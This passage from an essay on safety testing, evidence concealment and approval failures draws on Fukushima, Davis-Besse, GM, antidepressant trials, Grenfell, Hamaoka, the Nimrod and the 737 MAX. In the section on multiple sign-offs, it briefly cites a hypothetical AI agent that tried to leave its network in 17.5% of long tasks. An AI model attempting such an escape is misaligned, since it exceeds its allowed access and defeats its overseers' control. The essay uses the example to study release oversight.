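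The number of tests comes first. Suppose a product fails in a proportion *p* of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the developer cuts the test to 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1%. Over a million uses, these bounds correspond to about 1,000 and 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower in both cases, but the shorter test gives less reason to think so. The line "no failures observed" in a release report would look the same after either test.

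The length of each test matters when failures take time to appear. If the lags are exponentially distributed with an average of *m* weeks, the share of eventual failures that a test of *t* weeks reveals is:

share revealed = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

For failures that surface after 12 weeks on average:

| Length of test | Share of eventual failures revealed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 15% |
| 4 weeks | 28% |
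| 12 weeks | 63% |
| 36 weeks | 95% |

A two-week test reveals only 15% of eventual failures, so a team that sees three failures should expect about 20 from the same units in the end. If it tests 300 units and sees no failures, it can rule out a two-week failure rate above about 1%, but the eventual rate could still be as high as 6.5%.

The team can make up for some of the lost time by testing more units. With 3,000 units and no failures in two weeks, the upper bound on the eventual rate falls to about 0.65%, lower than with 300 units over 36 weeks. This works only if the units can fail from the first day, as the exponential formula assumes. If a failure needs two steps in a row, each taking six weeks on average, the average time to failure is still 12 weeks, but a two-week test reveals less than 5% of the eventual failures. If nothing can fail before the third week, a two-week test gives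 no information about the eventual rate, however many units the team tests.

The team also can't get the 12-week average from a test without failures. It can estimate the figure from similar products or from how the failure would come about, but both require judgement, and a manager under pressure to release will be tempted to assume a short lag.

Short tests are often unavoidable. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that companies eventually withdraw about 4% of new drugs for serious harms missed before approval. Testing every drug for ten years would catch more of these harms, but patients would go without useful drugs in the meantime. A more realistic aim is to report the length of the test next to its result and to keep checking for harms after release.

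### TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate

Some organisations respond to an early warning by asking for more research. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) did this at Fukushima Daiichi, its nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant had been running for decades, so the decision was whether to keep operating it unchanged.

The Japanese authorities licensed the plant assuming that tsunamis there would be no higher than 3.1 metres. In 2002 TEPCO raised the assumed height to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method relied on historical records and ignored prehistoric tsunamis, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

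Also in 2002, a government research body published an assessment implying that a great tsunami could start off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers simulated this by taking a model of the 1896 earthquake off Japan's northern coast and moving it about 200 kilometres south. Japan Press — Weekly (2011) reports that the resulting waves were between 8.4 and 15.7 metres high.

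Sakae Muto, a TEPCO executive, received the results in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the engineers' society to review its guidelines, TEPCO officials told reporters (*TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters*, 2011). The board never discussed the estimate, and the company didn't move its emergency generators to higher ground. TEPCO's own timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), lists the question as still "under consideration" in March 2011.

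A second line of evidence came from a tsunami in 869. TEPCO used a draft paper about it to calculate waves of more than 9 metres. It referred the matter to the society as well, and began digging for sediment the tsunami might have left. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, which gave it some reason for doubt. TEPCO explained the research to Japan's nuclear regulator in 2009, but the regulator asked for no specific protection.

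TEPCO met the regulator again on 7 March 2011, for 30 or 40 minutes. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes the meeting's three-page briefing paper, which Kageyama obtained for the Associated Press. The briefing paper mentioned waves of up to 10 metres, and TEPCO promised a new assessment by October. Masaru Kobayashi, the official in charge of earthquake safety, said he was seeing the estimates for the first time and asked for a speedy response.

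The regulator later said that TEPCO had reported its 2008 results at the meeting and that officials had told it to improve its facilities quickly. TEPCO denied receiving any such instruction, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. Even if given, the instruction could hardly have helped by then, because four days later a tsunami of more than 15 metres flooded the plant and knocked out its power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

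TEPCO maintained that its 2008 tsunami calculation was hypothetical, since nobody had a sound model of an earthquake in that place. The company had borrowed the model from a different stretch of coast, and the 2011 earthquake was not the one its engineers had simulated. The estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the tsunami's actual height, which makes it look more reliable in hindsight than it could have looked in 2008.

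The government inquiry accepted that the estimates were uncertain but thought TEPCO should have acted anyway. Records of past tsunamis are sparse, and a single wave could disable many safety systems at once. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament went further and called the direct causes "all foreseeable", as quoted in Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*.

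The courts eventually came closer to TEPCO's position. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, on charges of professional negligence. That June the Tokyo High Court overturned a 2022 order for four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. Both courts found that the executives hadn't had enough evidence to foresee a tsunami on this scale.

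These rulings don't show that waiting was good safety management. The judges had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to hold individuals liable. TEPCO could have decided to put a generator uphill, or to make a room watertight, on much weaker evidence.

Suppose TEPCO had put the chance of such a wave at 1 in 1,000 a year, a figure invented for this example. The chance of one arriving during the engineers' society's three-year study would then have been about 0.3%, so waiting would very probably have done no harm. But if the wave would have caused an accident costing 10 trillion yen, the expected loss from waiting was 30 billion yen. TEPCO could have compared that sum with the cost of temporary protection during the study.

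### The negotiated date at Davis-Besse

Nobody had ordered TEPCO to stop, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had gone as far as drafting such an order for Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio.

In early 2001, inspectors at another American plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, the reactor could lose cooling water. That August the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

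NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. After negotiations, the agency dropped the order and accepted 16 February 2002, with some extra precautions in the meantime. This was 47 days after the NRC's original date and 42 days before the company's, so it probably looked like a fair compromise. But choosing a date between the two did not slow the growth of the cracks. NRC staff estimated the extra risk and judged it acceptable, but their estimate covered only cracked tubes.

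When workers inspected the lid after the shutdown, they found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the high-pressure water. The lining held, so the delay hurt nobody, but neither side had known about the hole when they agreed on the date.

FirstEnergy bears much of the blame. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for more time, and it agreed to pay 28 million dollars. But the NRC's inspector general had concluded in December 2002 that the agency made its decision largely to limit the company's financial losses. The agency's leaders disputed this.

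The inspector general also found that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although its own standard was reasonable assurance of safety. FirstEnergy couldn't give that assurance without properly inspecting the lid, and the agreement postponed that inspection until February.

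## How is unfavourable evidence kept out of the file?

The most passive way to keep unfavourable evidence out of a file is to skip the inspection that would produce it, and the most active is to falsify the evidence. People can also leave a result unwritten, keep it from the approver, or restrict what their staff may say about it. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy put off a proper inspection of the reactor lid and gave the regulator false information.

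### Tests nobody runs and notes nobody takes

Whether a manager gains by skipping a test depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of failing a test, and a failure would force a hold. Under the permissive rule, an untested product is released, so testing lowers the chance of release from 100% to 80%. A manager who wants a release can only lose by testing. Under the cautious rule, the product is held until it passes the test, so the same manager has every reason to run it.

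A skipped test rarely looks like concealment, because every team skips some tests. To judge the motive, an investigator would have to know whether the team would have run the test if it had expected a pass, and the file seldom shows this.

A result that nobody writes down can be even harder to trace than a skipped test, which may at least leave a gap in the test plan. In February 2014 General Motors began recalling small cars whose ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position during driving. When that happened, the engine stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. Some of the company's engineers had known about the stalling for about a decade.

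General Motors hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Employees told him they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. His 2014 report to the board identified no written rule against taking notes.

The employees' belief was plausible, since opposing lawyers can obtain an engineer's notes and read out a careless sentence in court. But without notes, the next engineer to work on the fault has no record of the meeting, and if the people who were there later disagree about what they heard, nobody can settle the matter.

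### The antidepressant trials that doctors didn't see

People can also report a result to one audience and keep it from another. This is normally hard to measure, because researchers can't count trials they have never heard of. Antidepressants are an exception. American drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, state in advance how they will analyse it, and then report the planned results.

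Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. They then searched the medical journals for each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found no publication.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
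|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes (94%), but the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

In all 11 trials that changed from unfavourable to positive when published, the planned main result was non-significant, and the article presented another result as if it were the main one. Two of the articles reported the planned result less prominently, which is dilution. The other nine left it out, which is suppression, even though the trial was published.

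Turner and colleagues also measured how much better the drugs looked as a result. They used the effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%.

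By the FDA's numbers, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the average effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and reporting the remaining trials more favourably than the FDA did raised it to 0.41. The missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the favourable reporting for roughly 0.04.

The FDA had the full set of results when it approved these drugs, so doctors and patients were misled, not the agency. The drugs still did better than a placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than in the journals. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. A journal editor can suppress evidence without meaning to protect a drug, by rejecting negative results because they seem dull.

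Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared openly as failures. The share for the older drugs was 11% by the 2022 paper's count, which differs slightly from the table's.

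Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of them tested the same drug, vilazodone. The other two were published only in a joint article, which combined their results and used a different method from the one planned to account for patients who dropped out. Together, those choices turned two non-significant results into a significant one. The article reported the separate results on the fifth page of its results section.

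The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation about half as large as for the older drugs. When the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared. They think new rules requiring companies to register trials publicly probably helped, although lawsuits and bad publicity may have had the same effect. With only four drugs, it is hard to be sure the improvement is general. Both studies looked at whether the drugs worked, not at whether companies reported their harms.

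### What the Grenfell certifiers received

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the building with combustible cladding and insulation. In its final report in September 2024, the public inquiry blamed, among other causes, "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold these products.

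Arconic supplied the outer panels, which were made of two thin sheets of aluminium with polyethylene, a flammable plastic, between them. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or have them folded into shallow boxes called cassettes, which hung on rails. Arconic had both versions tested in France in 2004 and 2005, and the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the riveted panels. The inquiry concluded that Arconic "deliberately concealed from the market" the true extent of the danger, as quoted in the British trade magazine Inside Housing.

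Builders relied on a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses construction products. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the BBA issued it on 14 January 2008, and Arconic used it to sell the panels in Britain until after the fire. The certificate covered both versions and indicated that the panels could count as "Class 0", a British grade for surfaces that resist the spread of flame. Arconic had not given the BBA its bad results for cassettes.

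On 23 April 2014 Arconic sent this certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell, to support the use of its panels there. Another firm then folded the panels into cassettes. The certificate was genuine, but the certifier had never seen the test most relevant to the building.

Arconic rejects the inquiry's account. It says it sold a legal product, did not mislead any certifier or customer, and was not responsible for how others used the panels.

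Celotex, which made most of the insulation, went further and influenced the test itself. It wanted to sell a plastic foam called RS5000 for buildings over 18 metres tall. One way to justify this was to pass BS 8414, a British test in which a laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high, lights a fire at the bottom and measures how far and how fast the heat travels. Celotex failed on its first attempt, in early 2014.

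The inquiry found that the test wall for the second attempt contained two sets of fire-resistant boards "placed in critical positions to ensure that it passed". The wall passed, but the test report, as quoted by the radio station LBC, "omitted any reference to the magnesium oxide boards". Celotex then advertised RS5000 as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres.

The original test report is usually a good check on advertising, but it would not have helped a customer who distrusted Celotex's, because it described the wall without the boards. The customer would have needed the construction records or a witness to the wall's construction. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, should have been that witness, but the inquiry's chairman concluded that it "was complicit in that strategy", according to the NZ Herald.

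Kingspan made K15, a competing foam that accounted for about 5% of the tower's insulation. K15 had legitimately passed a BS 8414 fire test in 2005, but only as part of one particular wall. A BS 8414 result applies to the whole combination of cladding, insulation, gaps and fixings, and the same foam can burn differently behind different panels. Fox and O'Reilly report in *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* that the inquiry found Kingspan had presented K15 as suitable for any tall building and had "knowingly" created a false market for insulation from 2005 onwards.

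In 2006 Kingspan also changed how it made K15. When it tested walls containing the new version in 2007 and 2008, the results were disastrous, but it kept using the 2005 test to sell the product. In 2009 an organisation representing local building inspectors issued a certificate that wrongly stated K15 could count as a material of "limited combustibility".

Kingspan says contractors used K15 on the tower without its knowledge. The inquiry did not hold Kingspan responsible for Celotex's dishonesty, but found that it had created the conditions in which that dishonesty could flourish. Celotex was trying to enter a market where Kingspan already sold a similar foam for tall buildings. If one company hides a bad result and is not caught, an honest competitor appears to have the worse product.

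### Words to avoid at General Motors

Companies can also let staff record and circulate a problem while limiting the words they use to describe it. In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation on how to write about faults in its cars. It advised them to avoid "judgment words", replacing "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". It also listed dozens of phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap", "widow-maker" and "rolling sarcophagus".

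Some of this guidance is sensible. An engineer who writes "the engine cut out in 4 of 50 drives" is more useful than one who calls the car a deathtrap, because the first shows how often it fails. General Motors defended the guidance as an effort to make employees stick to facts.

The words "defect" and "safety" also matter legally, because American law gives a carmaker five working days to notify the road safety regulator once it has decided that a car has a safety defect. Employees who learn to avoid both words are less likely to write something that would force the company to make that decision. In May 2014 General Motors agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting the ignition fault late, and the regulator made it stop discouraging employees from using such words.

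According to Valukas, this kind of caution affected a bulletin about the switch fault that the company sent dealers in 2005. The bulletin left out the word "stall", which an employee explained was a "hot" word that might suggest the company ought to recall the cars. A mechanic whose customer complained of stalling could have searched for that word and missed the bulletin.

It is hard to know how much the vocabulary delayed the recall. Valukas emphasised a technical misunderstanding. The engineers had classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue, and for years many of them didn't realise that a car with the switch in the wrong position would also lose its airbags. Blunter wording wouldn't have corrected that misunderstanding, but it might have brought the fault to the attention of someone who knew about the airbags.

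### Twenty earthquakes at Hamaoka

In the most active cases, people put false evidence in the file. Chubu Electric, a Japanese power company, did this while trying to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, a plant on a stretch of coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The whole plant had been shut since 2011, after the Fukushima accident.

Chubu had to tell Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority how violently the ground might shake in an earthquake. Its engineers ran computer simulations, each of which produced a slightly different pattern of shaking, or "wave". The company told the regulator that it generated 20 waves for each scenario and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), employees first chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average.

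A file can mislead a regulator even when every result in it is a real output of the program. Suppose the simulations produce waves with an average strength of 100, but an engineer would prefer the plant to face only 80. He takes a wave of 80, keeps running the program until he has 19 more that average about 80, puts these 20 in the file and throws the rest away. A regulator who checks his arithmetic will find that the chosen wave is the closest to the average of the 20. The only false statement is the one about how he selected the waves.

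Chubu Electric's *報告の概要* (2026), a summary of what it told the government and the regulator that March, confirms that some analyses used a different method from the one the company had explained at review meetings. The company said it had not been able to confirm how this affected the choice of waves.

A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208, Xinhua reports. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and staff felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Whistleblowers raised the matter inside the company in 2019 and again in 2021, but senior managers dismissed their concerns.

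The regulator learned of the fraud in February 2025 from a report to its whistleblowing system, not from reviewing the file, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* explains. Chubu admitted the fraud that December and announced it publicly in January 2026. The regulator's staff later concluded that the fraud had continued after they began investigating, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). In September Chubu said it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. The reactors had stayed shut, so nobody had run them in reliance on the false data.

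### Should silence count as bad news?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately formalised the argument that a company unwilling to lie gains little by hiding a test result. If everyone knows the company has tested its product, its silence should look suspicious.

Suppose every product has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each score is equally likely. The developer knows the score and may publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. At first, readers might guess that a silent developer has a 3, the average of the five scores. Developers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by publishing. Only those with a 1, 2 or 3 would stay silent, so readers should lower their guess to 2.

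Now a developer with a score of 3 also gains by publishing. Readers' guess for those still silent then falls to 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only developers with a 1 are left, so readers can safely assume the worst of anyone who says nothing, and hiding a bad score gains the developer nothing.

The argument is valid, but its premises are strong. It assumes that developers can't falsify their results, so it doesn't apply to Hamaoka. It also assumes that publishing costs developers nothing, and that readers know a result exists and draw the right conclusion when they don't see it.

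In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, dropped the assumption that readers know a result exists. He considered managers who may have no information to disclose, when outsiders can't tell whether they do. A manager with nothing to report then looks the same as one who is hiding something.

The effect is easy to calculate for the five scores. Take 100 developers, of whom 50 never tested their products and 50 did, with ten at each score. The untested products are neither better nor worse than the others, so they average 3. If the developers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, there are 70 silent developers, and their average score is:

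(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 2.57

A developer with a 2 does better by staying silent, because well-informed readers will assume 2.57, while one with a 3 does better by publishing. So 20 of the 50 developers who ran tests hide their results, and the argument that everyone will be forced to publish holds only for those with a 3 or higher. If only ten of the 100 developers had not tested, readers would assume 1.71, and only those with a 1 would hide their results.

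These readers are as sceptical as they should be, and their guess of 2.57 is right on average, but they still can't tell the ten most dangerous products from the 50 untested ones. Skipped tests and missing notes are therefore useful to a company with something to hide, because they make "we have no evidence of that" believable. A committee could remove this advantage by holding back every product without a published score, but it would also hold back some good products that nobody had tested.

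In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the remaining premise, that readers draw the right conclusion. Volunteers played almost exactly the game described above. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or leave the message blank, but couldn't misreport it. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

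Senders revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Receivers guessed lower when a message was blank, but on average not low enough. When the researchers asked players what they expected, receivers overestimated the numbers behind blank messages. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses fairly well, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers. Receivers became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round and could see how often they had guessed too high.

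Like Boutron's experiment with clinicians, this one didn't test a safety committee, which may have a harder task than the players did. Receivers in the game could see that the message was blank and knew that the sender had a number. Someone reading a 200-page release report has to notice that a test is missing before becoming suspicious. Committees also rarely get the repeated feedback that helped the receivers, because most unsafe products don't fail at once and some never fail visibly.

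### Three clean tests out of ten

A developer can publish some results and withhold the rest, which is less noticeable than publishing nothing. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of failing each test, independently of the others. If a developer plans three tests, runs them and reports every result, the report will show no failures 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343).

Another developer runs ten tests on the same system and reports any three that it passes. This fails only if the system passes two tests or fewer, so the chance of a clean report is:

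1 − (0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸) = 0.998

The two reports would look identical. Each would list three tests and three passes, and all of the passes would be genuine. But if a 30% failure rate makes the system unsafe, the false reassurance rate has gone from 34% to 99.8%. The same calculation for better and worse systems shows what the reader loses:

| Tests run, with three passes reported | System fails 5% of tests | Fails 30% | Fails 50% |
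|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 34% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 94.5% |

A system that fails 5% of tests is two and a half times as likely to pass three tests in a row as one that fails 30%. If a reader initially thinks a system is equally likely to be either, an honest report of three passes lowers the chance that it is the worse one from 50% to 29%. With ten tests and a free choice of which three to report, the chance stays at 50%. Even two extra tests to choose from make a clean report much weaker evidence.

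A developer can keep unfavourable evidence out of the file without being dishonest. A team might run ten tests, decide after each failure that something was wrong with the set-up, and report the three tests it trusts most. Some of those decisions may be right, but if the team looks for set-up faults only after a failure, the reported results are skewed just as they would be by deliberate selection.

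If the committee knows that the developer ran ten tests, it can recover most of the withheld information by applying Grossman and Milgrom's argument to each missing result. When the committee counts every unreported test as a failure, a developer with seven passes will want to report all seven, and the committee can infer that the other three failed. A committee that doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell how many results are missing.

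## Why do several separate approvals fail together?

Organisations usually require several people to sign before a release, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty can't decide the outcome. The extra signatures add less protection than they appear to if each signatory checks only a small part of the product, or if they all rely on the same account of the evidence.

Suppose three people must sign off on releasing the AI agent in the earlier example, which tried to leave its network in 17.5% of long tasks. The head of testing confirms that her team ran the planned trials, a security engineer approves the firewall, and a lawyer confirms that the release report covers everything the law requires. All three may be right, but none has confirmed that the agent is safe on long tasks. An executive who sees three signatures may assume that all of them have.

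In British defence projects, a person could honestly "agree" or "endorse" a safety document without opening the test results. Agreeing formally confirms only that the document fairly represents the situation, as far as the person knows. Endorsing it confirms that it meets the relevant policy and good practice.

### The unfinished safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review. According to his executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and caught fire on a very hot duct. Manufacturers had built the danger into the aircraft in three stages between about 1969 and 1989.

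The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that should have identified this hazard. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a ministry project team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

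BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included the hot duct (Hazard H73). For many of the unresolved hazards, the company had written little more than a vague recommendation for further work.

When the parties met in 2004 to hand over the work, they knew very different amounts about it:

| | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
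| BAE Systems | Many hazards were unresolved | Gave the impression that the task was complete |
| Ministry project team | Had the reports, but hadn't read them carefully | Accepted and signed off the work |
| QinetiQ | Hadn't read the reports, and sent someone poorly briefed | Asked no searching questions, and later signed off the work |

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately concealed the scale of the unfinished work at these meetings. But he also blamed the other two for not reading the reports, which suggests they could have found the gaps themselves.

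Three organisations were involved, but none had clearly taken on the job of checking the whole safety case, and each could have been reassured by the others' involvement. The project team had an independent adviser, so it may have thought it didn't need to check every page itself. QinetiQ could assume that a customer would check what it had paid for. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case.

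The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In November 2004 a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The safety case wasn't finished until March 2005, so the team still had time to reconsider. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave had the benefit of hindsight when he called the accident avoidable. But H73 was already on the list of hazards, so the reviewers only needed to notice that nobody had finished assessing it.

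In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised. Cuts at the Ministry of Defence probably contributed too. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes how the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years.

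### Three reviewers and one summary

Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of catching it. If they read the original evidence and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the flaw is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose they all read the same summary, which omits the flaw half the time. When the summary omits it, nobody can catch it. When the summary includes it, they miss it 2.7% of the time, as before:

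0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.5135, or about 51%

These reviewers are just as skilled and careful as before, but together they are 19 times as likely to miss the flaw. More generally, if the summary omits the flaw with probability *q* and each of *n* reviewers misses a visible flaw with probability *m*:

chance that everyone misses it = *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*ⁿ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, so the total can never fall below *q*:

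| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, reading the original evidence | All miss the flaw, reading one summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 50.0% |

An organisation with three reviewers would therefore gain a lot by giving one of them the original evidence, and almost nothing by hiring seven more. The two who still read the summary would both miss the flaw 54.5% of the time, and the third would miss it 30% of the time, so all three would miss it in about 16% of cases (0.545 × 0.3).

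The difference also affects how much a reader should trust the signatures. Suppose one product in ten has the flaw and reviewers always approve a product without it. Three approvals based on the original evidence reduce the chance that the product is flawed from 10% to 0.3%, while three based on the shared summary reduce it only to 5.4%.

Even the 2.7% is optimistic, because reviewers who read everything can still make the same mistakes. If half of all flaws are obvious and half are obscure, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching an obvious flaw and a 45% chance of catching an obscure one, the average is still 70%. But 8.3% of flaws will now get past all three reviewers, nearly all of them obscure. Reviewers may also relax once someone else has signed. If the first has a 70% chance of catching a flaw, the second 50% and the third 30%, all three will miss it 10.5% of the time.

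### How the 737 MAX outgrew its approvals

The Nimrod's reviewers relied too much on one account of the work, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX's reviewers had different accounts of the same system, and few had a complete one.

Two of these airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, which led software called MCAS to push the nose down. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

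Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to moving the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, kept working from the earlier description.

Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS on 30 March 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know MCAS had been strengthened, and found out only after the first crash.

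An international panel of regulators thought the documents Boeing sent the FAA were part of the problem (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The documents did not present MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", Shepardson and Freed reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). The FAA also assigned too few specialists to the new design, and they knew too little about MCAS, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

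In simplified form, the approvals depended on one another. A single sensor is easier to accept if the software can move the tail only slightly. Stronger software is easier to accept if pilots will quickly correct a mistake. Leaving the software out of the manual is easier to accept if it will hardly ever operate. Each decision looks reasonable while the conditions it relies on hold, but Boeing's changes in 2016 undermined several of those conditions at once. A reviewer could have checked one decision thoroughly and still missed the danger by not looking at the others.

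The FAA also authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, because the regulator can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft and the manufacturer's staff know the design best. But the panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

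Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of this result but did not report it to the agency. Because the FAA had delegated authority to these employees, their signatures counted as its own, so it in effect approved the aircraft without learning of the test result.

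Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its harshest judgements about Boeing's motives may deserve some caution. The central finding, that the FAA didn't properly understand MCAS, is harder to dismiss because the international panel had reached it a year earlier. That panel's members came from the FAA itself, NASA, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

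Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the 737 MAX had complied with the certification rules. They may have been right, but if so, the rules allowed a design that was involved in two crashes in less than five months.

### Fifteen crashes, or a one per cent risk?

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add flight manual instructions on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, according to a summary of the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). The FAA's analysis of the remaining risk that December suggested that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

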